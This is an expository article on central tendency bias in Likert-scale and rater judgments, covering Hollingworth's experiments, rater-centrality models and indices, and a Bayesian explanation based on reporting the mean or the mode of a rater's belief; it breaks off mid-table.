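# Central tendency bias in Likert-scale ratings and how it distorts comparisons between rating methods

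## Rating scales and the pull towards the middle

Central tendency bias is the tendency of ratings to fall closer to the middle of a scale than the true values do. Psychologists first described it in judgments of length, weight and duration, and later applied the idea to managers' ratings of their staff and to answers on questionnaires. Researchers often test a new scoring method by comparing its scores with human ratings, and if those ratings cluster towards the middle, the comparison can give the wrong result.

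Suppose seven essays have evenly spaced levels of clarity, from 1 for the least clear to 7 for the clearest. A panel of readers scores each essay from 1 (very unclear) to 7 (very clear). The scores are invented but plausible.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it really stands | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Panel's rating | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

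The middle row shows the latent positions. An item's latent position, written t, is where it really stands on the quality in question before anyone turns it into a scale point. The main difficulty is that nobody can observe t in real studies. The bottom row shows the ratings. Researchers can use human ratings to judge a rating method, which is any procedure that gives items scores, such as another group of people, a formula, a different questionnaire format, or a computer program. Human ratings used this way are called reference scores, written h, and each one is often an average over several raters.

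The panel used three of the seven points on its scale, none of them near either end. It never scored an essay above a better one, but it tied A with B, and C with D and E.

### Likert items and the spacing of their numbers

The panel answered a Likert item, which is a single question with a few ordered options. (On its own, "item" will mean the thing rated, here an essay.) Likert items are named after Rensis Likert, an American social psychologist who published the technique in 1932. He proposed asking respondents a whole set of such questions on one topic and adding up the answers, which is why Arnold, McCroskey and Prichard, in *The Likert-Type Scale*, call it the method of summated ratings. Strictly, only the total is a Likert scale, though most people now use the phrase for a single question too.

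Adding up answers to several questions helps with central tendency bias, but less than one might hope. Eight questions scored from 1 to 5 give totals from 8 to 40, so the total is a much finer measure than any one answer, and careless slips in both directions tend to cancel. But a pull towards the middle that affects every answer stays in the total. Someone who belongs at 5 on all eight questions but always ticks 4 scores 32 instead of 40.

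The options on a Likert scale are ordered, but they may not be equally spaced. The usual terms for this distinction go back to Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. On an interval scale the steps are equal, as they are for temperature, where the difference between 2 and 3 degrees is the same as that between 4 and 5. An ordinal scale gives only the order. Larroulet Philippi, in *Against Prohibition*, uses the agree/disagree question as an example, since nobody knows whether the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree" equals the distance from "neutral" to "agree". Any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well on a strictly ordinal scale, so a city that grades its air from 1 to 5 could use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 instead.

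Designers have sometimes made the steps unequal on purpose. The manual *Procedures in employment psychology* advises making the second and fourth phrases of a five-phrase scale closer in meaning to the middle phrase than to the extremes, while printing all five at equal distances, because this spreads the answers out. On such a scale, the step from 3 to 4 is smaller in meaning than the step from 4 to 5.

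When the steps between points on a rating scale are unequal, averages can mislead. If three raters give one essay 3, 3 and 4, and another 1, 3 and 5, the first has the higher average, 3.33 against 3. Replacing each score x with 2 to the power x keeps the order of the scores but turns them into 8, 8 and 16 against 2, 8 and 32, so the second essay now has the higher average. Larroulet Philippi, who works through the same numbers for the hardness of minerals, argues that such averages can still be useful. One essay has the higher average under every renumbering that keeps the order if its share of ratings at or below each point of the scale is never larger than the other essay's, and is smaller for at least one point. When neither essay meets this condition, as here, comparing averages can still be reasonable for someone who has grounds to think the steps are not too unequal.

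The spacing problem affects the definition of central tendency bias as well as the use of averages, because "nearer the middle" is a claim about distance. The panel gave the worst essay a 3 and the best a 5. The readers may have avoided the ends of the scale, or they may equally have reserved the word "very" for a handful of essays in a lifetime, which would make the step from 5 to 6 enormous. We can't tell which from the ratings alone. The seven-essay example avoids this problem by assuming that the latent positions and the ratings share the same evenly spaced scale.

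Westland (2022), in *Information loss and bias in likert survey responses*, treats each answer as an unseen, continuous belief sorted into one of a few bins. Westland tested whether the answers to an American airline's customer survey, with 14 questions and 125,387 respondents in 442 groups, looked like binned draws from a bell curve. They mostly did, though their distribution was somewhat flatter, and Westland concluded that little information is lost. This is mildly reassuring about the binning, but it doesn't show whether answers were pulled towards the middle. A bell curve that shrinks to half its width is still a bell curve, and the airline had no independent record of how good its seats and meals were.

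### Hollingworth's lines and squares

The pull towards the middle was known before Likert-scale questionnaires existed. The German physiologist Karl von Vierordt reported in 1868 that people who reproduce a series of time intervals make the short ones too long and the long ones too short. On average, people reproduce one interval in between correctly, and experimenters called it the indifference point. They also found indifference points for weight, brightness and distance. They spent decades looking for the true values, but their estimates differed widely, ranging from about 70 mm to 600 mm for arm movements.

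The American psychologist H. L. Hollingworth suspected that there was no true value to find. For his *The Inaccuracy of Movement* (1909), three observers who could not see their hands traced a slit with a pencil, waited two seconds, and tried to draw the same length on blank paper. The slits came in three overlapping sets of seven, from 10 to 70 mm, 30 to 150 mm and 70 to 250 mm, so the 70 mm slit was the longest in one set, the third shortest in another and the shortest in the last. In the set of short slits, observers overshot the 10 mm line by about 3.5 mm and undershot the 70 mm line by about 10 mm, and the error changed sign near the middle.

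The indifference point, the length that people reproduced best, changed from set to set. Wearden (2024), in *Vierordt's Law for Space and Time*, also concludes from Hollingworth's monograph that this point depended on the range of lengths used. Hollingworth also reported that a length judged outside any set showed negligible error, and that the pull weakened when there were longer gaps between judgments. Both findings suggest that the set causes the pull.

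Drawing a line involves habits of the arm, so the next study used a matching task instead. "The Central Tendency of Judgment" (1910), reprinted in Hollingworth's *Experimental Studies in Judgment* (1913), describes the experiment. Students at Barnard College looked at a grey cardboard square for five seconds, rested their eyes on a dark screen for another five, and then picked the matching size from thirty squares on a wall. Ten students worked through sets of five sizes, and each new set dropped the smallest square and added a larger one. When the 7 cm square was the largest in its set, students chose a match that was on average 0.21 cm too small. Over the next four sets, the average error for that square was −0.01, −0.11, +0.39 and, when it was the smallest, +0.31 cm.

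Hollingworth thought that one could hardly ask for better evidence, but it is weaker than that. The students overestimated nearly all the squares, so the pull towards the middle appears only as a gradual change in a larger error. The sets also always moved upward in size, so a habit of choosing bigger squares as the session went on would have produced much the same result. A second experiment, with six students, kept the small squares and added bigger ones. The results for the small squares matched the prediction, with the error on the 4 cm square growing from +0.10 to +0.68 cm, but the results for the big squares did not, at least on the simplest reading. The error on the 20 cm square was +2.63 cm when it was the largest in its set, and fell to +1.57 cm by the end, when the set included four bigger squares. A pull towards the middle should have made the error rise. Hollingworth's explanation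 was that the students had meanwhile grown more and more used to the small squares, which is possible but seems ad hoc.

Later work treats the effect as well established. In *Bayesian Accounts of the Central Tendency of Judgment*, Mamassian collects examples from timing, colour and estimates of distance walked.

Meanwhile, the phrase also came into use in personnel work. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace this use to Kingsbury, who in 1922 listed a "fear of making distinctions" among the faults of people who rate others. A definition from 1977 describes a rater who is unwilling to give extreme ratings in either direction. In this setting, raters judge people on a printed form and the supposed cause is reluctance, whereas Hollingworth had in mind something close to perception.

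### Two centres

Hollingworth's students judged squares as closer to the middle of the range of sizes they had seen, whereas a cautious manager's ratings move towards the midpoint of the rating scale. These two middles can differ, but the example of the seven essays doesn't show this, because the essays average 4 and the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale is also 4.

Textbooks have also blurred the difference between the midpoint and the mean. Saal and colleagues quote a typical definition from 1971 in which raters cluster around the "'middle' or mean" of the scale, as if the two had to coincide. A manager who gives everyone a 5 or a 6 out of 7 has bunched the ratings, but not at the midpoint. Saal and colleagues therefore propose using "central tendency" only for bunching at the midpoint, and "restriction of range" for bunching anywhere. This rule is sensible for appraisal forms, but it would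 exclude the effect Hollingworth described whenever the items were mostly good or mostly bad. It is more convenient to use "central tendency" for a pull towards either centre, as long as one says which centre is meant.

An experiment could test whether ratings move towards the centre of the essays seen or towards the printed midpoint of the scale. Two groups of readers would use the same 1-to-7 scale, one rating only essays A to E, whose values average 3, and the other only C to G, whose values average 5. Both groups would rate essay D, which has a value of 4. If ratings move halfway towards the centre of the essays seen, D would get 3.5 in the first group and 4.5 in the second. If they move towards the printed midpoint, which is 4, D would get 4 in both.

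Readers may also stretch the scale to fit the essays they are given, so that D, the second-best essay in the weak group, earns a 5 or 6 there by contrast. That pushes D's rating the opposite way, and the two effects could cancel, leaving a flat result that looks like a pull to the printed midpoint. It would help to run the reverse experiment as well, in which everyone reads the same essays but the range of options on the form varies.

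The answer options in Hollingworth's experiment were thirty squares on a wall, which stayed the same while the sets changed, so a change in the options cannot explain the shifting errors. There is also little sign of a pull towards the middle of the wall display, which ran from 2.5 to 50 cm, since students overestimated even the 40 cm square by more than 4 cm. The response options may still matter in other tasks. Mullally (1967) concluded in *The Effects of Exposure Time on the Error of Central Tendency* that most of the pull in the thesis's data was probably an artifact of how the stimulus and response scales were constructed.

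### The compression factor

Once it is clear which centre is meant, a single number can describe the strength of the pull. Call the centre m. An item's true distance from the centre is t − m, and the compression factor k is the share of that distance that survives in the rating:

h = m + k(t − m)

The ratings are undistorted when k is 1, and every item gets the same score, m, when k is 0. Central tendency bias means that k is below 1.

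If m = 4 and k = 1/3, essay G's rating is 5, because its latent position of 7 is 3 above the centre and a third of 3 is 1. Essay F, at 6, comes to 4⅔, which rounds to 5, and essay E, at 5, comes to 4⅓, which rounds to 4. The lower half mirrors the upper, and all seven results match the panel's ratings. These ratings do not determine k exactly, because any value between a quarter and a half gives the same seven whole numbers. Averages over many raters are less coarse and allow a better estimate of k if the latent positions are known.

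Hollingworth knew the true lengths because he could measure them with a ruler. In the set of short slits, participants reproduced lines of 10 to 70 mm as roughly 13.5 to 59.8 mm. The spread shrank from 60 mm to about 46 mm, so k was about 0.77 based on the two endpoints. A single k is a simplification, though, because the longest line shrank by almost three times as much as the shortest line grew.

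Most things that people rate, including essays, can't be measured directly, so human scores are the only standard available, and researchers judge other rating methods by how close they come to those scores. *Procedures in employment psychology* recommends judging a rating method by the agreement between raters, and looks at correlation, similarity of averages and similarity of spread. The average gap between a method's scores and the human scores mixes these together. If the human scores are compressed, a method can have a large gap either because it is bad or because it spreads the items out as far as they really lie. For the seven essays, a method that gave every latent position exactly would be twice as far from the panel's scores, on average, as one that answered 4 every time, although only the exact method would put the essays in order.

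## How to tell the bias from other reasons for middling scores

The example showed central tendency bias in the ratings of the seven essays only because it supplied the essays' latent positions. Without those positions, we would know only that the panel gave two 3s, three 4s and two 5s, and such scores can arise in several ways. The bias is a gap between ratings and latent positions, so middle scores alone can't establish it.

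The simplest alternative is that the essays really are middling. If a teacher had already removed the very weak essays and nobody had submitted an excellent one, ratings from 3 to 5 would be accurate and the compression factor k would be 1. Selection like this is common. *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2021) includes a study of a German language exam in which about half of the 206 examinees were drawn from people who had scored near one of two borderlines in the lower part of the scale. A rater who seldom gave those examinees' essays the top score may have been right.

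### Habits of the rater

Other explanations concern the rater. The table shows the scores that five rating habits would produce for the seven essays, with every score rounded and kept within the 1-to-7 scale.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Central tendency (k = 1/3 around 4) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Midpoint responding (a 4 for every second essay) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
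| Extreme responding (k = 2 around 4) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Restriction of range (k = 1/3 around 6) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Severity (two points too low) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Midpoint responding is the habit of ticking the middle option whatever the question. It brings a rater's scores closer to the middle on average, so it fits the definition of central tendency bias. Unlike with a steady pull toward the middle, though, some of the scores reflect the rater's judgment of the essay and the others are unrelated to it. This can reverse the order of two essays, as when the midpoint responder in the table puts B above C and E above F. A steady pull can create ties but never reverses the order.

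Averaging over raters hides this difference. Suppose each of many readers gives a 4 to a random third of the essays and the correct score to the rest. Essay G then averages 6, the same score a panel with k = 2/3 would give it. The two panels differ only in their individual ratings, which are 7s and 4s in the first panel and 6s in the second.

Psychologists call a habit like central tendency bias a response style. According to *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, a paper on personality tests for job applicants, response styles tend to be stable over time and to carry over from one trait to another. This helps researchers spot them, since someone who picks the middle option on many unrelated topics probably isn't reporting a moderate opinion on each. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* points out that midpoint responding can appear only on scales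 with an odd number of points. A six-point scale therefore removes it, though a cautious person can still stick to 3 and 4.

Extreme responding, the opposite of central tendency bias, is a preference for the two end options. It amounts to a k above 1 until the scores reach the ends of the scale. A panel may well contain people with each tendency. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, a study of job-satisfaction questionnaires, cites earlier estimates that 25 to 30% of respondents prefer the extremes and 11 to 33% prefer the middle.

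Restriction of range, where ratings bunch anywhere on the scale, also gives a small k, but the centre m need not be the midpoint. The narrow row around 6 in the table is hard to interpret because a generous rater scoring good essays would produce something similar.

A severe rater consistently scores too low, and a lenient one too high. Severity lowers every essay's score by roughly the same amount, while compression shifts the scores of essays far from the centre more. One essay may not be enough to distinguish them, since the severe rater and the central one both give G a 5, but the weak essay C gets 1 from the severe rater and 4 from the central one. The distinction breaks down near the ends of the scale. The severe rater can't score below 1, so A, B and C are tied, and the bottom of the scale is compressed without any pull towards the middle.

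### A midpoint that means "don't know"

Respondents sometimes tick 4 out of 7 for reasons other than their judgment of the item. They may have no opinion, find that the question doesn't apply, want to say "it depends", or prefer not to admit something.

Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024), in *Neither agree nor disagree*, analysed a survey that asked 1,606 Americans the same personality questions twice, once with five options and once without the neutral one. When the neutral option was missing, more than 90% of the people who had chosen it moved to plain "agree" or "disagree", and the rest, up to 10% on some scales, moved to the strong versions. Kankaraš and Capecchi conclude that most people use the midpoint properly. This is a reasonable reading, but someone with no opinion who has to choose would probably pick a mild option too, so the experiment is better at detecting hidden strong views than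 a lack of opinion.

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, report a 2008 British survey in which interviewers asked each of 3,113 people one of three questions, about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. The interviewers then asked anyone who chose "neither" whether they had an opinion right in the middle or no real opinion. The vast majority of the middle answers were what Sturgis and colleagues call "face-saving don't knows". They had deliberately picked topics that few people think about, so the share would presumably be lower for a question about, say, one's own job. Even so, a researcher who treated those answers as 3s on a five-point scale would mostly have mistaken a lack of opinion for a moderate one.

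People may also choose the neutral answer to dodge a question. The neutral answers in Kankaraš and Capecchi's data were least informative on the scales for honesty and agreeableness, where a frank answer may be unflattering. This may help explain why 56.4% of respondents in *A mixed-binomial model for Likert-type personality measures* gave the neutral answer to "I'm not known for my generosity". That paper counts a preference for an option as bias when people choose it more or less often than predicted by a binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of heads in a few coin tosses. With five options, a binomial distribution gives the middle one at most 37.5%, far less than the generosity question received. But this compares the answers with a formula, and nobody knows how generous the respondents were.

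*When middle really means 'top' or 'bottom'* (2016) examined a personality questionnaire with a statistical model that doesn't assume an order for the options, and found that for some questions the middle option didn't behave like an intermediate answer.

If a 4 means "don't know", it contains no information about the latent position and is best counted as a missing answer. Offering a separate "no opinion" box only partly helps. Kankaraš and Capecchi describe an earlier experiment in which people chose "neither" on a five-point scale more often than they chose "no opinion" when it was offered beside a four-point scale.

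### Two hard cases

A rater who gives 4 to everything shows the most extreme central tendency bias (k = 0) if the items differ, but rates perfectly if every item really is a 4. The definition therefore applies to a set of ratings compared with a set of latent positions, whatever the rater's motives. Caution, boredom and ignorance would all produce the same column of 4s. The definition doesn't apply to a single score, since this rater scores essay D correctly and the bias shows only in the scores for the other six essays.

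The other hard case is an item that half the raters score 1 and half score 7. The average is 4, though nobody chose 4. What this means depends on the item:

- If the item belongs at 7, half the raters are badly wrong and the average is three points too low. The reference score is pulled towards the middle although no rater is.
- If it belongs at 4, the average is right and every single rater is wrong, in the direction of extreme responding.
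- If the raters are judging different things, as when an essay is clear to physicists and opaque to everyone else, it has two latent positions and the 4 describes neither.

The standard deviation is worth reporting along with the average because it at least distinguishes these ratings from a case where everyone answers 4. It is 3 here and 0 in that case.

A milder version of the problem affects any average near the end of a scale. Raters who misjudge an item that belongs at 7 on a 7-point scale can only score it too low, so their average will fall below 7 even if none of them is cautious.

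### What detection needs

There are two ways to find out whether a rater compresses scores. One is to compare the ratings with a known truth, as Hollingworth did with a ruler. Essays can't be measured that way, but examiners can use ones that a group of experts has scored by consensus, although the experts may have compressed their scores too. The other way is to have several raters score the same items and look for someone whose scores vary less than the others'.

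Comparing raters with each other reveals only the differences between them, which is a serious limitation. If everyone on a panel has a k of 1/3, nobody stands out. Eckes (2017) notes in *Rater effects* that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate. This is worrying for anyone who uses human averages as reference scores, because averaging doesn't remove a pull toward the middle that the whole panel shares.

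### A model of rater centrality

Language testers call central tendency bias "rater centrality" and usually estimate it with Rasch models, a family of statistical models. *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, by Jin and Eckes, uses a version that Jin and Wang published in 2018.

1. Each examinee has an ability, each scoring criterion (such as fluency) has a difficulty, and each rater has a severity. All three are numbers on one common scale. Subtracting the difficulty and the severity from the ability gives the examinee's net standing with that rater on that criterion.
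2. Between each pair of neighbouring scores there is a threshold, the net standing at which both scores are equally likely.
3. Each rater also has a centrality weight ω (omega), and the model multiplies all the thresholds by it. A weight above 1 spreads the thresholds apart, so that a performance has to be better to get the top score and worse to get the bottom one.

Written as a formula, with P for the probability of a score and τ for a threshold, this is:

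ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = net standing − ω × τ(k)

where k, here only, stands for a score and not for the compression factor.

Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 4, with the thresholds Jin and Eckes use in their simulations (−0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75), and an examinee has a net standing of 1. A rater with ω = 1 gives this examinee the top score about 44% of the time, and the average score is about 3.2. An equally severe rater with ω = 3 gives the top score only 13% of the time, and the average drops to about 2.6. For an examinee with a net standing of −1, the higher ω raises the average by the same amount.

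A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties, severities and weights that best fit all the ratings. Some essays need more than one rater, because otherwise the model couldn't distinguish a central rater from one who happened to get average essays.

Eckes and Jin applied this model to two sets of essays from the same German exam, scored on a four-point scale from 2 to 5. The weights ran from 0.69 to 1.44 in the larger set, which had 307 examinees and 18 raters, and from 0.80 to 1.32 in the smaller set, which had 12 raters. Centrality was largely separate from severity, with a correlation of −0.52 in one set and −0.11 in the other. Two raters with almost the same average severity had weights of 1.27 and 0.82.

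The rater with the highest weight had an average score of 4.52 out of 5, so the scores were bunched near the top rather than in the middle. When a rater is this lenient, leniency is hard to distinguish from centrality, and the margin of error on this rater's weight was at least twice anyone else's.

These weights also can't show whether raters as a group favor the middle of the scale. Eckes and Jin had no expert scores to use as an anchor, so they had to fix the average weight at 1. A weight of 1.44 means that a rater favors the middle more than their colleagues do, and the average would still be 1 if the whole group favored the middle.

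Taking centrality into account changed the 307 examinees' ranks by four places on average, and one examinee's by 24. If a course had admitted the top 20, three of those places would have gone to different people. This compares two models rather than a model with the truth, but the model with centrality weights fit the data somewhat better. In *A new item response theory model for rater centrality*, Qiu, Chiu and colleagues (2022) simulated their data, so they knew the examinees' true abilities. Using a different model, they found that ignoring centrality led to poor estimates of ability and made the scores look less reliable than they were.

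The more recent *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) gives each rater separate thresholds and a separate discrimination, meaning how closely the rater's scores follow quality. It also allows a rater's score to depend on the previous examinee. Discrimination matters here because a careless rater is easy to mistake for a central one. Both give good and bad essays similar scores on average, but the careless rater's scores are scattered over the scale instead of bunched near the middle.

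### Simpler indices, and one that can point the wrong way

Fitting a model with centrality weights takes some expertise, so examiners often use a simpler statistic. One of the best is the residual–expected correlation. The examiner fits an ordinary model that accounts for raters' severity but not their centrality, and uses it to calculate the score each essay should get from each rater. The residual is the actual score minus this expected score, and the index is the correlation between one rater's residuals and expected scores.

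In the example, if the expected scores for essays A to G were 1 to 7 and a rater gave the panel's scores, the residuals would be +2, +1, +1, 0, −1, −1 and −2. They fall as the expected scores rise, with a correlation of −0.98. A rater who was simply harsh would show no such trend. Testers tend to suspect centrality when the correlation is below about −0.30.

Jin and Eckes compared this index with three others. Infit is the average squared residual, scaled so that 1 is normal. Many testers have read a value below about 0.75 as a sign of centrality, since a rater who always stays near the middle of the scale should be unusually predictable. The threshold spread is the standard deviation of a rater's own thresholds, which should be large for a central rater. The raw spread is the standard deviation of the scores the rater gave.

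Jin and Eckes simulated 25 raters with known centrality weights, from 0.17 to 3.69, and checked how well each index recovered them. Every examinee was scored by two raters. When the scoring criteria were similar in difficulty, all four indices did well. With 1,000 examinees and four criteria, the correlations with the true weights were between 0.89 and 0.98 in size. They then made two of the four criteria easier and the other two harder, in three steps:

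| Index | Sign if it works | Small difference | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infit | − | −0.71 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Residual–expected correlation | − | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Threshold spread | + | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Raw spread | − | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.96 |

Low infit helped identify central raters when the criteria differed little in difficulty, but it stopped helping as the difference grew and then became misleading. A central rater gives much the same score on an easy criterion as on a hard one, so when the criteria differ a lot, the rater's scores fall far from the expected ones and infit rises. The most central of the 25 raters had an average infit of 0.90 with a small difference between the criteria and 1.45 with a large one, where a tester looking for low values would have missed that rater.

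The near-perfect results for the threshold spread follow largely from how Jin and Eckes generated the data. They multiplied every rater's thresholds by the centrality weight, so the spread of the thresholds is the weight times a constant, and with enough data the correlation has to be close to 1. The failure of infit doesn't depend on this choice.

Jin and Eckes found less clear results in real data from a speaking test in which 31 raters used both a four-point and a three-point scale. An index that captures a lasting tendency should rank the raters similarly on both scales. The correlation between the two was 0.09 for infit, 0.36 for the residual–expected correlation, 0.57 for the threshold spread and 0.76 for the raw spread. The raw spread needs no model, but its higher correlation may partly reflect differences between examinees, because raters scored different groups and one with a varied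 group would have had a large raw spread on both scales.

### How common the bias is

*Zero party data between hype and hope*, an article about customer surveys, gives the usual view that people avoid the ends of scales, and quotes Stevens, who called the tendency "one of the most obstinate" in psychology. Jin and Eckes likewise describe rater centrality as widespread and hard to remove by training. With Hollingworth's lines, where the truth is known, k is about 0.77, which shows that the pull can be substantial. For most questionnaires and exams, however, there is no direct estimate of its strength. The figures for midpoint responding count people with a particular habit, and the centrality weights compare raters only with each other.

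Some ratings show no obvious pull toward the middle. In *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours*, Malik, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 60 people 114 short animations of jelly, liquid, smoke, fabric and breakable solids. Some people saw fully rendered materials, while others saw only moving outlines or dots. They rated how dense, flexible, wobbly, fluid and airy each material was on a slider from 0 to 1. The slider always started in the middle, which if anything favoured middling answers, but the ratings piled up at 0 and 1. Malik and colleagues concluded that central tendency bias did not appear to be present.

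Random clicking can't explain the two clusters of ratings, because raters agreed with each other. The average correlation between two raters was 0.82 for the full animations, 0.75 for the outlines and 0.66 for the dots. The overall average rating would have been misleading because it would have fallen between the clusters, where there were few ratings.

Ratings clustered at the ends of the scale, however, are no more conclusive than ratings clustered in the middle, because the materials may have been extreme. But the instructions defined a fluidity of 0 as an object that "will not flow at all", so 0 is the correct rating for a solid block. Ratings of 0 for such objects rule out a strong pull towards the middle in clear-cut cases, but not a mild one for materials such as a thick jelly, whose true place on the slider nobody knows.

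## Reporting the average or the most probable value

Centrality indices measure how much a rater's scores bunch in the middle, but they don't explain why. The usual explanations fault the rater, for example for laziness or fear of taking a strong position. The philosopher Igor Douven offered one that doesn't in *A Bayesian Perspective on Likert Scales and Central Tendency* (2018). Someone who has just read an essay is rarely certain what score it deserves. They might think it is probably a 7, quite likely a 6 and just conceivably a 3, but the form accepts only one number, so they have to reduce these possibilities to a single answer. Douven argues that central tendency bias is a natural outcome of how people do that, and reports two studies that support the idea.

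A rater's belief distribution is the set of probabilities the rater gives to each scale point being the right one for an item. The explanation is Bayesian because it treats beliefs as probabilities that people revise as evidence comes in. Sadakata, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings*, asked listeners to rate how song-like short clips of speech sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. They summarise Douven as claiming that a mid-scale answer is rational for someone who is unsure, while an extreme answer needs strong evidence. The arithmetic supports this if raters report something like the average of their belief distribution and not its most probable value.

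### Three summaries of one belief

Suppose a reader has the following belief about an essay:

| Scale point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .02 | .03 | .05 | .10 | .15 | .25 | .40 |

The reader could report the mode, the most probable value, which is 7. The median is 6, because the probability of a rating of 5 or lower is .35 and the probability of 6 or lower is .60. The mean, the sum of each point multiplied by its probability, is 5.68.

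Which summary is best depends on what mistakes cost. Statisticians express this as a loss function, a rule that attaches a penalty to each size of error. With squared error, a miss of two points costs four times as much as a miss of one. With absolute error it costs twice as much, and with all-or-nothing error every miss costs the same. For this essay, the expected penalties for four possible reports are:

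| Report | Squared error | Absolute error | Chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.74 | 1.42 | 85% |
| 5.68 (mean) | 2.28 | 1.22 | 100% |
| 6 (median) | 2.38 | 1.12 | 75% |
| 7 (mode) | 4.02 | 1.32 | 60% |

For any belief distribution, reporting the mean minimizes the expected squared error, reporting the median minimizes the expected absolute error, and reporting the mode minimizes the chance of being wrong.

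For squared error, call the essay's latent position T, since the reader is uncertain about it, and call the report r. Writing E for an expected value, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

E[(T − r)²] = Var(T) + (E[T] − r)²

The variance, Var(T), is the average squared distance of T from its mean. It is 2.28 here, whatever the reader reports. The other part is zero when r equals the mean and grows as r moves away from it. Statisticians therefore call the mean of the belief distribution the least-squares estimate.

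For absolute error, raising the reported value by a small step brings it closer to all the probability above it and takes it further from all the probability below. The expected error therefore falls as long as more than half of the probability is still above the reported value, and stops falling at the median.

For all-or-nothing error, the best report is the mode, because the chance of being right is the probability of the chosen point. The mode is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, where "a posteriori" means after seeing the evidence. *Bayesian Models of Perception and Action* (Ma, Kording and Goldreich, 2022) gives the same two rules for people judging sights and sounds: the MAP estimate when only accuracy counts, and the mean when the aim is a small squared error.

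Suppose the reader holds the mirror-image belief about another essay, with .40 on 1, .25 on 2 and so on. If the reader reports the mode, the two essays score 7 and 1, which are 6 points apart. If the reader reports the mean, they score 5.68 and 2.32, which are only 3.36 points apart. The median gives 6 and 2, which are 4 points apart.

On a real form, the reader who averages can't tick 5.68. Their best option is the whole number nearest the mean, because the penalty depends only on the distance from the mean. They therefore tick 6 and 2, the same numbers as someone who reports the median.

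Because of this rounding, a reader who averages needs strong evidence to tick 7. The mean must be at least 6.5, and probability on any other option lowers it by at least one point times that probability. At least half of the probability therefore has to be on 7, and more than half if the rest isn't all on 6. A reader who reports the mode needs only for 7 to be more probable than any other option, which is possible with a probability of .20. A reader who averages can tick 4 without any minimum probability on it, even while thinking it very unlikely.

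### Why the answers differ mainly near the ends

The mean and the mode are the same when a reader's belief about the rating has a single peak and is symmetrical around it. For example, a reader who assigns a probability of .40 to a rating of 4, .20 each to 3 and 5, and .10 each to 2 and 6 will report 4 under any of the three rules.

Near the end of a bounded scale, a belief can hardly stay symmetrical, because the scale allows doubt in only one direction. Take the belief just described and slide it up the scale. When it peaks at 6, the .10 that belongs at 8 has nowhere to go, and when it peaks at 7, the same happens to the probability at 8 and 9. If the reader drops the impossible values and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, the results are:

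| Most probable point | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the belief | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.78 | 6.43 |
| Nearest option | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

In this case the pull towards the middle is absent at 4 and 5, small at 6 and more than half a point at 7. The compression factor k assumes that the pull grows steadily with distance from the centre, so no single k describes these reports well. On a whole-number form, the pull shows up only as a tie between an essay that is probably a 7 and one that is probably a 6. If the reader moved the excess probability onto 7 instead of dropping it, the mean at the top would be 6.6, which rounds to 7, and the form would show no compression.

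Averaging moves the reported rating towards the longer tail of the reader's belief. When an item is near an end of the scale, that tail usually points towards the middle, so averaging produces central tendency bias. When an item is near the middle, averaging a lopsided belief may push the rating outwards instead. For example, a reader who thinks an essay is probably a 4 but might be a 7 has a mean above 4.

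In a master's thesis, Epstein (2025) compared people's answers to the same questions on two occasions, using three datasets with 3,427 respondents and 70,514 observations in total. Answers tended to move away from the nearest end of the scale, and they moved further the closer the original answer had been to that end. Epstein found that random error and regression to the mean did not fully account for this pattern. The pattern is what one would expect if people who tick 7 also have 6 and 5 in mind, but it supports Douven's account only weakly, because someone at the end of a scale who changes their answer for any reason can move only inwards.

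The mean also depends on how confident the reader is. If the reader became surer about the first essay, with .60 on 7, .25 on 6, .10 on 5 and .05 on 4, the mean would rise from 5.68 to 6.40, although the most probable value would still be 7. Two essays with the same most probable value can therefore get different mean ratings because the reader knows the subject of one of them better. The same problem arises when people rate something twice. Sadakata and colleagues' listeners rated each clip after hearing it once and again after eight repetitions. In a design like this, a higher second rating could in principle mean that the clip sounded more like song or that the listener had become surer.

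Very confident raters should show hardly any pull toward the middle of the scale, whether they report the average or the most probable value. This is consistent with ratings of animated materials that clustered at the ends of the slider, which Malik and colleagues interpreted as a sign of strong categorical impressions.

### Averages of uncertain beliefs spread less than the truth

The effect of averaging on the spread of scores doesn't depend on the ends of the scale. Suppose a reader scores 200 essays. For 100 of them, the reader's probabilities are those in the example, with .40 on 7. For the other 100, the probabilities are reversed, with .40 on 1. Suppose also that the probabilities are accurate, or calibrated, so that 40 of the first 100 essays really belong at 7, 25 at 6, 15 at 5 and so on.

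| | Score for promising essays | Score for unpromising essays | Standard deviation of all 200 | Average score of the essays that belong at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent positions | varies | varies | 2.26 | 7 |
| Reader reports the mean | 5.68 | 2.32 | 1.68 | 5.52 |
| Reader reports the median | 6 | 2 | 2.00 | 5.81 |
| Reader reports the mode | 7 | 1 | 3.00 | 6.71 |

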